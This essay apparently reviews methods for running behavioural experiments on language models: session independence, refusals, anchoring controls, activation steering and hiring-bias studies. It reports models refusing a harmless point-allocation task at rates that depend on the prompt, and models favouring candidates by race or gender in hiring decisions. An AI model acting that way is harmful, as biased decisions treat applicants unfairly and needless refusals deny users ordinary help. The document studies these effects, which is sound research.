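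When answers vary little, even a small effect can be statistically significant. Suppose custom changes a rating by 0.1 points and there are 1,000 answers per condition. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error is 0.11 and the effect is not significant. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.02 and the same effect is more than four standard errors from zero. Zhang and colleagues generated as many simulated observations as each human experiment had, but matching the sample sizes does not by itself make the significance tests comparable, because the number of people needed for a reliable result depends on how much people differ, and a model's answers can differ less.

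Zhang and colleagues found that changing the temperature and related settings often brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one, and did so more consistently than asking the model to reason step by step. This may help to forecast how widely orders or bids will vary, but it doesn't create new subjects. If half of a jury pool always gives the cyclist a 3 and the other half always gives an 8, a model at a high temperature could produce the same mixture from a single prompt. Each juror would give the same answer again next week, but the model's answer would vary at random from session to session.

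### When copies of a model serve as the population

In some experiments, the lack of variety changes the result as well as its precision. One example is a test of the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose asked a model to state a preference and estimate the percentage of others who would agree, then compared this estimate with the actual share. That share came from repeated sessions with the same model, whereas in a human experiment it comes from the other participants.

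The model underestimated agreement in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, the reverse of the human effect. The sessions agreed with one another far more than people do, while the model's estimates stayed close to what would be reasonable for people, so Bose doesn't interpret the underestimates as modesty.

Suppose a model prefers cycling to taking the bus in 90% of sessions, while 60% of people prefer cycling. If a session that prefers cycling estimates that 75% of others would agree, its estimate is 15 points too low for other sessions and 15 points too high for people. Because the direction of the bias depends on who counts as "others", Bose recommends an external reference population. The same problem affects any measure that compares an answer with the distribution of everyone's answers, such as a test of whether drivers think they are better than average.

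### Planning and analysing the experiment

A researcher should first decide what the result is supposed to apply to, because this determines what to sample.

| The claim is about | The experiment needs many |
|---|---|
| One model's response to one fixed prompt | Sessions |
| One accident, however someone describes it | Wordings |
| Negligence cases in general | Accident cases |
| Different simulated jurors | Personas |
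| Language models in general | Models with different training |

The analysis should then treat these sources of variation as random. For wordings, a suitable equation is

Y = a_j + (δ + w_j)·t + e,

where a_j is the average rating for wording j when t = 0, δ is the overall effect, w_j is that wording's deviation from it, and e is the variation between sessions. Statisticians call a_j and w_j random effects. Including a_j but leaving out w_j is an easy mistake, because the analysis then allows some wordings to produce higher ratings but assumes that custom has the same effect in all of them. With 20 wordings and 50 sessions per condition, this would give a standard error of about 0.07 instead of 0.19. An omission of this kind is one possible reason why Pagliaro's two analyses disagreed.

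If the experiment also varies the accident case, persona and model, the equation needs similar terms for them. Clustered standard errors are an alternative, and they allow all the answers in a group to deviate together. They work best with several dozen groups and can be badly wrong with four accident cases or eight models. Answers are also grouped in experiments with several rounds, such as those of Feng and colleagues, where the 60 prices from one persona belong together because the persona sees its profit after each round and can adjust the next price.

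Registering a plan in advance is even more important than in experiments with people, because these experiments are so easy to repeat. Suppose custom has no effect on average, but σ_w is 0.8. A researcher who tries ten wordings has about a 67% chance of finding at least one with a true effect above 1 point. Running 5,000 sessions per condition with that wording would give a tiny p-value and a misleading conclusion. The plan should fix the wordings, cases, models, settings, number of sessions, main comparison and rule for missing answers. Bose wrote a design document before collecting data and released it, so readers can see what changed and why. For example, it included a scoring rule that Bose later abandoned because a single score hid the differences between tasks.

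A small pilot can show how many wordings the main experiment needs. If the pilot estimate of σ_w is 0.8 and the researcher wants a standard error of 0.2 with 50 sessions per condition, the formula gives (0.64 + 0.09)/0.04, or about 18 wordings. The main experiment should use new wordings, so that the researcher can't select those that worked in the pilot.

This kind of planning is harder for models because nobody can draw a random sample of independently trained systems. With eight models, it is usually safer to report eight separate effects, name the exact versions and limit the conclusion to those versions.

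## Whether sessions are really separate, and which answers go missing

Comparing averages across sessions only works if no session influences another and missing answers don't distort the comparison. A script that sends plain API requests usually keeps sessions separate. Some researchers use public chat websites instead, where a new chat may not start empty.

### Money illusion in separate chats

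Money illusion is the tendency to judge sums of money at face value and ignore inflation. *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) tested six models on seven problems that Shafir, Diamond and Tversky published in 1997. In one problem, Ann gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation, while Barbara gets a 5% raise in a year with 4% inflation. Ann does better in real terms, because Barbara's raise buys only about 1% more. When asked who was doing better economically, the models chose Ann in 98% of their answers, while 71% of people chose her. When asked who was happier, the models chose Ann in 47% of their answers, while 36% of people did.

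Ciganovic and colleagues used the free websites with default settings and mostly kept the original wording. Some problems had several versions, which made twelve scenarios in total. Each model answered each scenario ten times, and every scenario had its own chat.

The separate chats prevented some obvious carryover. In a single chat, a model that had just explained why Ann was better off might have called her happier too, to be consistent. Another problem offers a seller two contracts, one with a fixed price and one with a price that follows inflation. The models chose the second contract in 100% of answers when the text described real profits, 60% when it described sums of money and 72% when it did neither. If all three versions had been in one chat, a model could have noticed that they described the same choice.

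Even in separate chats, some replies correctly identified a scenario as an example of money illusion, and a few mentioned the 1997 study. The article doesn't say whether the researchers were logged in, whether memory or web search was on, or when they collected the answers, so we can't be sure that the chats were independent.

### What can connect or change the sessions

A feature that carries information between sessions breaks the rule that one subject's condition must not affect another's answer. Other features add random variation, which makes the estimate less precise. A change during data collection can also bias the comparison if one condition runs before the other.

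| Feature | Carries information between sessions | Adds noise | Biases conditions run at different times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past chats | Yes | Yes | Yes, because later chats have more to draw on |
| Account settings and hidden system prompts | No | Not while they stay the same | If they change |
| Web search | Not normally | Yes | If the search results change |
| Model updates | No | Some, if the order is random | Yes |
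| Routing between versions of a model | No | Yes | If the mix of versions changes |
| Rounding differences under server load | No | Yes | Possibly, but probably only slightly |

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources that can shape a new chat, depending on the user's plan and region. BGR reported that free accounts had also gained a "lightweight" ability to refer to past chats. With this feature on, the tenth chat about Ann and Barbara could draw on the previous nine, and the answers might agree more than they otherwise would. The influence would be hard to trace because ChatGPT doesn't search the history for every response, and the list of sources it may show under an answer can be incomplete.

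A fixed custom instruction carries no information between sessions, but every session receives it. If an account's instructions describe the user as an economist, the model may favour real values in every scenario. The instruction could also change the difference between the model's answers to two scenarios, for example by making the model less sensitive to how a contract is described.

Temporary chats only partly separate sessions. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they can now use existing memories and custom instructions unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message. They don't create new memories, so one temporary chat can't influence the next, but all of them may draw on the same old ones. OpenAI's older announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, said that temporary chats "won't use memory", so a researcher who relied on it would now be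 using the wrong setting.

Web search could bring the 1997 study into the context even if the model had never memorised it. Search results change from week to week, and one version of a question may trigger a search more often than another. ChatGPT can also use its memory of the user to write the search query.

### Changes behind an API

An API request avoids most of these features, but the provider still controls part of what the model receives. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching shows a hidden system message of the company's own instructions ahead of anything the developer writes. An experiment therefore tests the model together with these instructions. Changing the reasoning effort can change part of the hidden text, so a researcher who compares low and high effort may be changing more than they intended.

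A provider may also update the model or its instructions during data collection. Suppose the cyclist's average rating is 5 in the 10% condition and 7 in the 90% condition, and an overnight update raises both by 0.5. If the researcher runs the 10% condition before the update and the 90% condition after it, the averages are 5 and 7.5, and the effect seems to be 2.5 instead of 2. If the researcher makes the calls in random order and half of them come before the update, the averages are about 5.25 and 7.25, and the difference is again about 2.

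Random order doesn't help as much if the update changes the effect itself. If the effect rises from 2 to 3 halfway through, the overall estimate is about 2.5, which is wrong for both versions. If the researcher recorded the time of every call, they could at least analyse the two halves separately.

Requests can also go to different versions of a model on the same day. Marks and Vollberg reached their models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. They warn that it may send requests for the same model name to different installations over time, or to copies with different quantisation (the numerical precision at which the weights are stored). OpenRouter doesn't offer fixed versions or report the temperature it applied. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2 accept only 1.0, so some of the differences between models may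 come from temperature.

OpenAI chooses a machine partly by current load and partly by a hash of the first tokens after its hidden message. If the prompt begins with the percentage of cyclists who use lights, prompts from the two conditions could tend to go to different machines. This makes no difference if all the machines run the model identically, but putting the percentage later in the prompt is an easy precaution.

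Even identical copies of a model can give slightly different results because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A busy server handles many requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of such additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, so answers may vary even at temperature 0. This should mostly add noise. It would bias the comparison only if the conditions ran under different loads and the rounding happened to favour one rating.

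### Why caching doesn't pass on answers

Prompt caching saves the provider from repeating a calculation, but it doesn't give the model a memory of earlier requests. As a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate numbers called key-value states, which it uses to refer back to earlier tokens. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the server can reuse the saved numbers for that part, and the model processes only the text after it.

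The saved numbers depend only on text that the two requests share, so they add no information to the second request. If two cyclist prompts are identical up to the percentage, the server can reuse its work up to that point, but the first session's percentage and rating come after it and don't enter the second session. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* states that caching doesn't affect how the model generates its output and that organisations never share caches. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, so a short vignette wouldn't be cached.

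Caching could let one user of an application find out whether another user had already sent a particular text, by trying different prompts and checking which ones use the cache. This is a privacy problem, but it doesn't put the other user's text into the model's context.

### When refusals depend on the condition

Random assignment makes the two groups of sessions comparable, but researchers usually analyse only the sessions that produced a usable answer. If the condition affects which sessions produce one, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

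Bose found this in a task based on the minimal-group experiment, which tests whether people favour their own group even when the groups are trivial. The model, gpt-oss-120B, had to divide points between its own group and another. In the textbook version, the groups were based on a preference for the painter Klee or Kandinsky. In the novel version, a coin toss assigned the model to a group with a nonsense name. The model often declined to divide the points, and the table shows how often it did so without a persona, with 160 calls in each condition.

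| Groups | Experiment unnamed | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Coin toss | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Naming the experiment increased refusals for the painters' groups and reduced them for the invented ones, perhaps because it made clear that the invented task was a harmless exercise. With either the agreeable or the sceptical persona, the refusal rate never exceeded 4.4%. Comparing sessions with and without a persona would therefore mean comparing a nearly complete set of answers with one that has many missing.

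Bose's program at first classified the refusals as unreadable answers because it searched for typical refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, and the model had written curly ones. Deleting the unreadable answers would have removed the main finding of this task.

If a model refuses more often in one condition than in the other, the results can show an effect where there is none. Suppose 40 out of 100 sessions would favour their own group in each of two conditions. In the first, 24 of those 40 refuse, which leaves 16 out of the 76 sessions that answered, or 21%. In the second, 10 of the 40 refuse, which leaves 30 out of 90, or 33%. The conditions now appear to differ by 12 percentage points.

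Replacing the missing answers with new ones doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues excluded invalid answers in their budget experiment and continued until each run had 25 valid ones. This hardly mattered there, because only one run of one model produced any invalid answers. If refusals were frequent, the same procedure would give each condition the same number of answers but still leave out the sessions that ended in a refusal. It would also put more of the later calls in the condition with more refusals. Wang's team recorded the share of invalid answers, but only four of the twelve published studies they reviewed had reported it.

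Researchers can also reduce refusals by changing the prompt, but this may change what they measure. In the money-illusion study, the models often gave indecisive answers during preliminary tests, so Ciganovic and colleagues told them to answer in the requested format. The question of whether Ann or Barbara was happier allowed only those two answers, and the responses split almost evenly. Some models may have picked a name only because the prompt required one. The published percentages combine all six models, so they don't show whether each model's answers varied or some models always chose Ann and others always chose Barbara.

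An answer that a program reads incorrectly can be worse than a missing one because it looks like ordinary data. Marks and Vollberg's program took the last number in each reply as the rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the program recorded a number from the explanation in 25 of 2,400 trials. In 14 of these, the wrong number was within the permitted range, so a range check could not have caught it. Marks and Vollberg found the errors by rechecking the stored replies. They had not kept the replies in which the program found no number, so nobody can check those for refusals.

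### How much the missing answers could matter

Researchers can calculate the smallest and largest effects that the missing answers allow. Suppose 10% of the answers are missing when few cyclists use lights and 24% when most do. The remaining ratings average 5 and 7, so the effect appears to be 2 points. Each missing rating could be anything from 0 to 10.

| Lights in the town | Average of the answers given | Missing | Average if every missing answer is 0 | Average if every missing answer is 10 |
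|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few cyclists | 5.00 | 10% | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| Most cyclists | 7.00 | 24% | 5.32 | 7.72 |

The smallest possible effect is 5.32 − 5.50 = −0.18, and the largest is 7.72 − 4.50 = 3.22, so the apparent effect of 2 points could be zero or slightly negative. The gap between these bounds is the sum of the missing shares times the length of the scale, or (0.10 + 0.24) × 10 = 3.4 points. Running more sessions doesn't narrow the gap if the refusal rates stay the same. Sampling error adds further uncertainty to both bounds.

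The bounds are narrower if the researcher can justify a smaller range for the missing answers. If none of them would have been below 3 or above 9, the effect lies between 0.64 and 2.68. But the answers the model gave can't by themselves justify this assumption, since the sessions in which it refused may be the unusual ones.

For Bose's task, the calculation shows that the remaining answers reveal little. When the prompt named the experiment, average favouritism on an index from −1 to 1 was between 0.215 and 0.248 for the painters' groups and between 0.134 and 0.146 for the invented groups. Each range covers the sessions without a persona and those with the agreeable one. Because of the refusals, the true difference without a persona could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. Bose therefore treats the refusals as the main result and the favouritism as secondary.

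Missing answers are a much smaller problem in Arbel's negligence experiment, where only 15 of 5,544 were unusable. Even if all 15 had been in one condition of the runs with personas, they could have changed the 9.71-point effect of common practice by at most about 0.23 points.

These bounds assume that each session that refused would otherwise have given a rating. This makes sense for a person who skips a question but has an opinion. It is less clear that it makes sense for a model, which may have no underlying rating. If the researcher wants to know how the model treats real users, the refusal is the behaviour to study.

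Every session either refuses or doesn't, so comparing refusal rates keeps the full benefit of random assignment. In Bose's named conditions, the rates differed by 13.8 percentage points between the painters' groups and the invented ones. If we treat the calls as independent, the 95% interval is about 6 to 22 points.

### Running and reporting the experiment

A researcher should use an API and request a dated version of the model, not a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. A downloaded open model is even safer, because nobody else can update or withdraw it. When the provider withdrew the base version of Llama 3.1 405B (the model before its training as an assistant), Marks and Vollberg had to use ratings collected months earlier with an older prompt.

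Researchers should randomise the order of calls across conditions, including retries after technical failures. For each call, they should save the time, the full prompt, the requested settings, the model version that the provider reports and the complete reply, even if the program can't parse it. Someone should then read a sample of the unparsed replies from each condition. The results should list refusals, formatting errors and failed calls separately for each condition, followed by the bounds if the rates differ noticeably.

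If only a chat website is available, the researcher should use a new account without custom instructions, turn off memory and web search where possible, and record these settings and the dates. The company still controls the hidden instructions and chooses the model version.

*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends reporting the exact models, dates, means of access, settings and prompts, preferably in the main text. It also recommends summarising the other models and prompts the researchers tried.

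Researchers are less likely to forget these details if they use a checklist such as *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for studies that use language models in the behavioural and social sciences. Its items include the exact model version and date of access, whether the calls were separate, whether web search or persistent memory was on, and how the researchers handled missing or malformed answers. It has no specific items for the order of the calls or refusal rates by condition, so researchers should add both.

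Marks and Vollberg completed this checklist for their October 2026 paper. They reported that every call was stateless and used no web search or memory, details missing from the money-illusion study. They also disclosed that the temperature applied to some models is unknown and that the weights' precision may have varied. The checklist couldn't correct either problem, but readers can take both into account when they compare the models.

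## Whether a measured effect shows a stable tendency in the model

Suppose a researcher has kept the sessions separate, accounted for every missing answer and tested twenty wordings. The cyclist's negligence rating is 2 points higher when 90% of cyclists use lights than when 10% do. This result could support any of three claims:

- Changing these words changes the model's answer.
- The model responds to the idea behind the words, which is that using lights is common practice.
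- The model has an internal representation of common practice, and this representation drives its ratings.

Random assignment establishes only the claim about the words, because the researcher randomised the words. Arbel's test establishes no more than that, since it checks only the direction in which the ratings move. Yet Arbel says he wants to probe a model's "true latent representations", and he concludes that some models have internalised a "geometry" of reasonableness. That conclusion is about the inside of the model, so it needs other evidence.

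### Testing for the idea behind the words

The two versions of the cyclist prompt differ both in how common lights are and in whether they contain a large or a small number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) reports that irrelevant numbers in a prompt can shift a model's judgements. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), anchoring was the only bias tested that went in the same direction as in humans, and no amount of extra reasoning reduced it. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced it very slightly, but the test had only five questions and the result wasn't quite significant.

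A researcher can separate the effect of custom from the effect of the number by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The table shows how much the rating would change in each comparison for two hypothetical models.

| Change in the prompt | Model that responds only to custom | Model that responds only to the number |
|---|---|---|
| Share using lights goes from 10% to 90% | +2 | +2 |
| "Hardly anyone" uses lights becomes "nearly everyone" | +2 | 0 |
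| Share riding without lights goes from 90% to 10% | +2 | −2 |
| Share riding red bicycles goes from 10% to 90% | 0 | +2 |

A real model may respond to both custom, with effect c, and the number, with effect n. If these effects add, the ordinary wording gives an effect of c + n, and the wording about riding without lights gives c − n. If the researcher finds effects of 2.4 and 1.2 points, then c = 1.8 and n = 0.6. The red bicycles provide a check, because their effect should also be about 0.6. A very different figure would mean that the effects don't add, or that the model handled the word "without" incorrectly.

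*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a similar control for anchoring. The model sees the same high and low numbers presented either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. The anchoring index is

[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)].

Suppose the numbers are 10 and 90. If a model estimates 20 and 60 when they come from the reliable source, its index is ln 3 / ln 9 = 0.5. If it estimates 30 and 40 when they come from the generator, its index is 0.13. The difference of 0.37 measures how much the model distinguishes useful numbers from useless ones. A model with an index of 0.5 in both cases would be reacting to the numbers regardless of their source.

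Paraphrases test whether the effect depends on a particular word. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how social norms emerge among simulated agents, replaced suggestive descriptions on a scale of cooperation with more neutral ones. The main effect didn't depend on any single word or phrase, but some models were more sensitive to the wording than others. The study sensibly treats these replacements as sensitivity tests rather than exact paraphrases, since new wording can slightly change the meaning. For example, if "90%" is replaced with "nearly everyone", which may suggest 95% or 99%, a slightly different effect wouldn't prove that the model ignores the underlying idea.

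Jaeger and Arbel used only two percentages, which can't show how the rating changes as the share of cyclists with lights grows. One model could raise its rating steadily from 5 at 10% to 7 at 90%, while another could give a 5 whenever lights are rare and a 7 as soon as most cyclists use them. Both would show an effect of 2 points. But if the share rises from 60% to 80%, the first model's rating rises by half a point and the second's doesn't change. Testing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would distinguish them. A model that copies the number onto the rating scale would also produce a steady rise, even if it isn't sensitive to custom, so the researcher should also test the same five levels with the share who ride without lights.

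### New settings and roles

If an effect appears only in stories about cyclists, it doesn't show that the model is generally sensitive to common practice. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeats a famous experiment in which people estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but leaves that question out of the main analysis because models may have memorised it. The other questions use the same prompt structure to ask about other groups of countries. This guards against models recalling the famous question, but the settings are still very similar.

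*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) creates 2,430 versions of one anchoring test by combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. A researcher could similarly vary a test of the effect of common practice by using scenarios about a landlord without smoke alarms and a dog owner without a lead, and by asking for a verdict or advice to an insurer instead of a rating.

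The role that the prompt gives the model can affect its apparent tendencies as much as the story can. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, gave ten models the tasks from 12 human studies. They scored each model by the estimated probability that its answers and the human data supported the same conclusion about an effect. With no role, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.50 on individual judgement and 0.51 on strategic games. With a detailed backstory, it scored 0.67 on individual judgement but only 0.20 on the games.

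An effect that survives all these tests may still come from a related concept rather than the one being studied. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes informational influence, where other people's choices are evidence about what is right, from normative influence, which is pressure from the group itself. Cyclists may use lights because they have seen accidents, or because their neighbours would disapprove if they didn't. If a model rates the cyclist more harshly only when the reason is accidents, it is treating custom as evidence of danger, and calling it sensitive to social norms would be misleading. Stating the reason and varying it at random would separate the two influences, and would also stop the model from assuming a different reason in each condition.

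### What could be read from a model and what could be changed

None of these controls shows what happens inside the model. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) used the realisation effect, from behavioural economics, to look for the internal cause of a response. The effect is that people who have lost money tend to take more risk while the loss is still on paper, for example when a share has fallen but they haven't sold it, and less once the loss is settled, or "realised". The usual explanation is that people consider an open loss together with the next bet, so a chance to break even looks attractive.

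Walsh and Barkett wrote short gambling stories with eleven combinations of paper and realised outcomes. They asked 25 models for the next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and for a preferred level of risk from 1 to 5. The models responded to the conditions, but not as people do. For instance, they bet more after larger realised losses than after smaller ones, whereas research on people had found that realised losses reduce risk-taking.

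Walsh and Barkett then looked for the distinction between paper and realised outcomes inside Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Each layer of a model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. For 756 pairs of prompts, they averaged the activations at layer 18 for the realised versions and subtracted the average for the paper versions. This gave them a direction along which they could score any prompt. If the direction captures the distinction, the realised version should score higher in each pair, whereas guessing would identify the realised version half the time.

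| Prompts | Pairs | Realised version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Used to find the direction | 756 | 89.2% |
| Similar prompts, held back | 756 | 91.1% |
| Betting and investment decisions | 324 | 80.6% |
| New prompts written by DeepSeek | 28 | 92.9% |
| New decision prompts written by DeepSeek | 12 | 75.0% |

The distinction was clearly readable, although the last row corresponds to only 9 of 12 pairs. To test whether it influenced decisions, Walsh and Barkett steered the model by adding the direction to its activations while it answered. A push of 50 towards "realised" raised the average wager by 7.24 francs, and an equal push towards "paper" raised it by 11.80 francs. If the direction controlled the wager, the two pushes should have had opposite effects. The median change was zero at every strength they tried.

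Walsh and Barkett also checked whether prompts with higher scores led to higher wagers. Wagers were initially about 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in score. When they controlled for differences between the prompts, such as the topic and the amount of money, the figure fell to about 5 francs and was no longer significant. A researcher who relied on the first correlation could have mistaken a difference between prompts for a cause of the model's behaviour.

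When a researcher can read a distinction from a model's activations but can't use it to change the model's behaviour, the evidence supports only the claim that the activations contain the distinction. This claim is modest because the two kinds of prompt use different words, which the activations are bound to reflect. The direction may just separate finished things from unfinished ones.

The failed steering is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the distinction. Walsh and Barkett steered the model while it labelled each story as "realised" or "paper". A push of 100 towards "realised" raised the share of "realised" labels only from 14.0% to 19.8%. If steering could barely change the label, we shouldn't expect it to change a wager. This test used a slightly different direction, and some prompts repeated the instructions, so it isn't a very good check either.

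The pushes may also have been too small. In the decision prompts, the realised and paper versions differed by about 137 points on average. If the pushes are in the same units, only the largest, at 150, exceeded that difference. Walsh and Barkett reply that a weak push should still have produced opposite effects in the two directions, but random variation could hide a small effect, and they give no margins of error. They also changed only one layer at the last token. Finally, Gemma 3 4B may not have the effect at all, in which case steering it couldn't reveal the cause. The behavioural results combine 25 models, so they don't establish that this one bets differently after paper and realised losses.

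### Why an absent effect can mislead

An experiment without steering can also miss a tendency that appears under other conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models pairs of job applications that differed only in details signalling race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With sparse prompts, the share of candidates the four open models would interview differed between races by at most about 2 percentage points.

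Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture, and kept the instructions against discrimination the same. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Adding information about Meta produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their headline figure is a gap of up to 12 points, but some combinations of model, context and instruction against discrimination produced gaps of up to 15. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

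The gaps also depended on other parts of the prompt. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, the gap from Meta's description disappeared. It returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. In that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected almost everyone. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so those passages don't explain the result.

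The models accepted nearly everyone with the sparse prompts, which may have hidden a preference, but this probably explains only a small part of the increase in the gap from 2 points to 11. Mistral recommended interviews for 87% of candidates with the sparse prompt and 40% with the realistic one. Suppose the model's scores for candidates follow a bell curve, and it accepts everyone above a cut-off. A small advantage changes more decisions when the cut-off is near the middle, where there are more candidates. The same advantage would then produce a gap about 1.8 times as large at 40% acceptance as at 87%, which would increase a gap of 2 points to 3.6.

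There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with newer models. The closest later study, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), tested fourteen models on about 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.12 points. Every later model either favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. But the study used a single fixed prompt, so it doesn't show whether extra detail would have changed the gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash's racial gap was only 0.37 points in this test, compared with at least 6 points with Meta's description. This fits the earlier finding, but the two studies also used different applications and instructions.

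An average can also hide an effect when differences in opposite directions partly cancel out, as in Gao and colleagues' data. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white candidate in 953 and the Black candidate in 443, which left a gap of 2.12 points. Each of the newer models, including those with no significant gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs (2.3% of the total), so the name sometimes changed the decision even when the average gap was close to zero. Comparing two names associated with the same race would show how often any change of name has this effect.

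Other evidence suggests that some differences are fairly stable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that seven of the ten models tested were biased against men in at least one industry, and that changing the content of the résumés made little difference. It also notes that results conflict between studies, perhaps because the tasks and job descriptions differ. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore limit the conclusion to the kinds of prompt tested and report how large an effect the data can exclude.

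Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' activations, with more success than Walsh and Barkett. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find directions associated with race and gender, then moved the activations to a neutral point along these directions at every layer and token. The gaps in the open models fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. This is good evidence that differences along these directions helped cause the unequal decisions. But the change also had side effects. One model, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, and its acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%.

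### What "latent" should mean

Some of the disagreement about latent sensitivity arises because "latent" has different meanings in different fields. In psychological testing, a latent trait is something researchers infer from a pattern of answers, such as anxiety from a questionnaire. In machine learning, "latent" often describes activity inside the model. The cyclist experiment could show a latent sensitivity in the psychological sense without providing any evidence about the model's activations.

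On a behaviourist view, "sensitivity" should mean only a stable effect across many prompts. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) take this approach in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They chose to study the distribution of models' answers rather than any reasoning process. They asked 26 models for reasonable quantities in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, and compared the answers with people's. The models broadly followed human judgements, but their answers were less varied and more favourable to governments and companies. A chatbot's answer about notice affects the tenant who asked for it, regardless of how the model produced it.

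Researchers also apply this standard to people. Jaeger did not examine jurors' brains before concluding that they respond to custom. Outside researchers can't access the activations of many commercial models, so requiring internal evidence would rule out any claim about those models' sensitivity.

Walsh and Barkett disagree when the claim is that a model makes decisions the way people do. For that claim, they require evidence that the relevant representation causes the behaviour. Researchers can test only a small share of possible prompts, and a model that relies on superficial features may pass those tests and behave differently elsewhere. In the hiring results, for example, models that looked fair with sparse prompts no longer did when the prompts were less sparse.

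Similar behaviour can also have different causes. Owusu and colleagues traced anchoring through the internal connections of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The connections that mattered for low numbers also worked well for high numbers in the same model, but they carried over less reliably between versions of a model from before and after assistant training. A behaviourist can reply that this matters only if the two versions eventually behave differently.

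Researchers could test whether evidence from inside a model helps predict its behaviour in new settings. They could measure how strongly several open models respond to custom in ten settings, and how much changing an internal representation of custom alters those responses. They would then use both measurements to predict the models' behaviour in ten new settings. If the earlier behaviour predicted the new results well and the internal evidence added nothing, the result would favour the behaviourists, who hold that behavioural evidence is enough. If models with similar earlier results behaved differently in the new settings, and the internal evidence predicted those differences, there would be a practical reason to require internal evidence.

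In a small study, Karvonen and Marks looked for internal features related to race and gender while the models still seemed fair, and found a possible link between these features and the gaps that appeared later. They drew no firm conclusion, because they had tested few models and could have analysed the data in many ways. Their attempts to predict which instructions against discrimination would fail gave inconsistent results.
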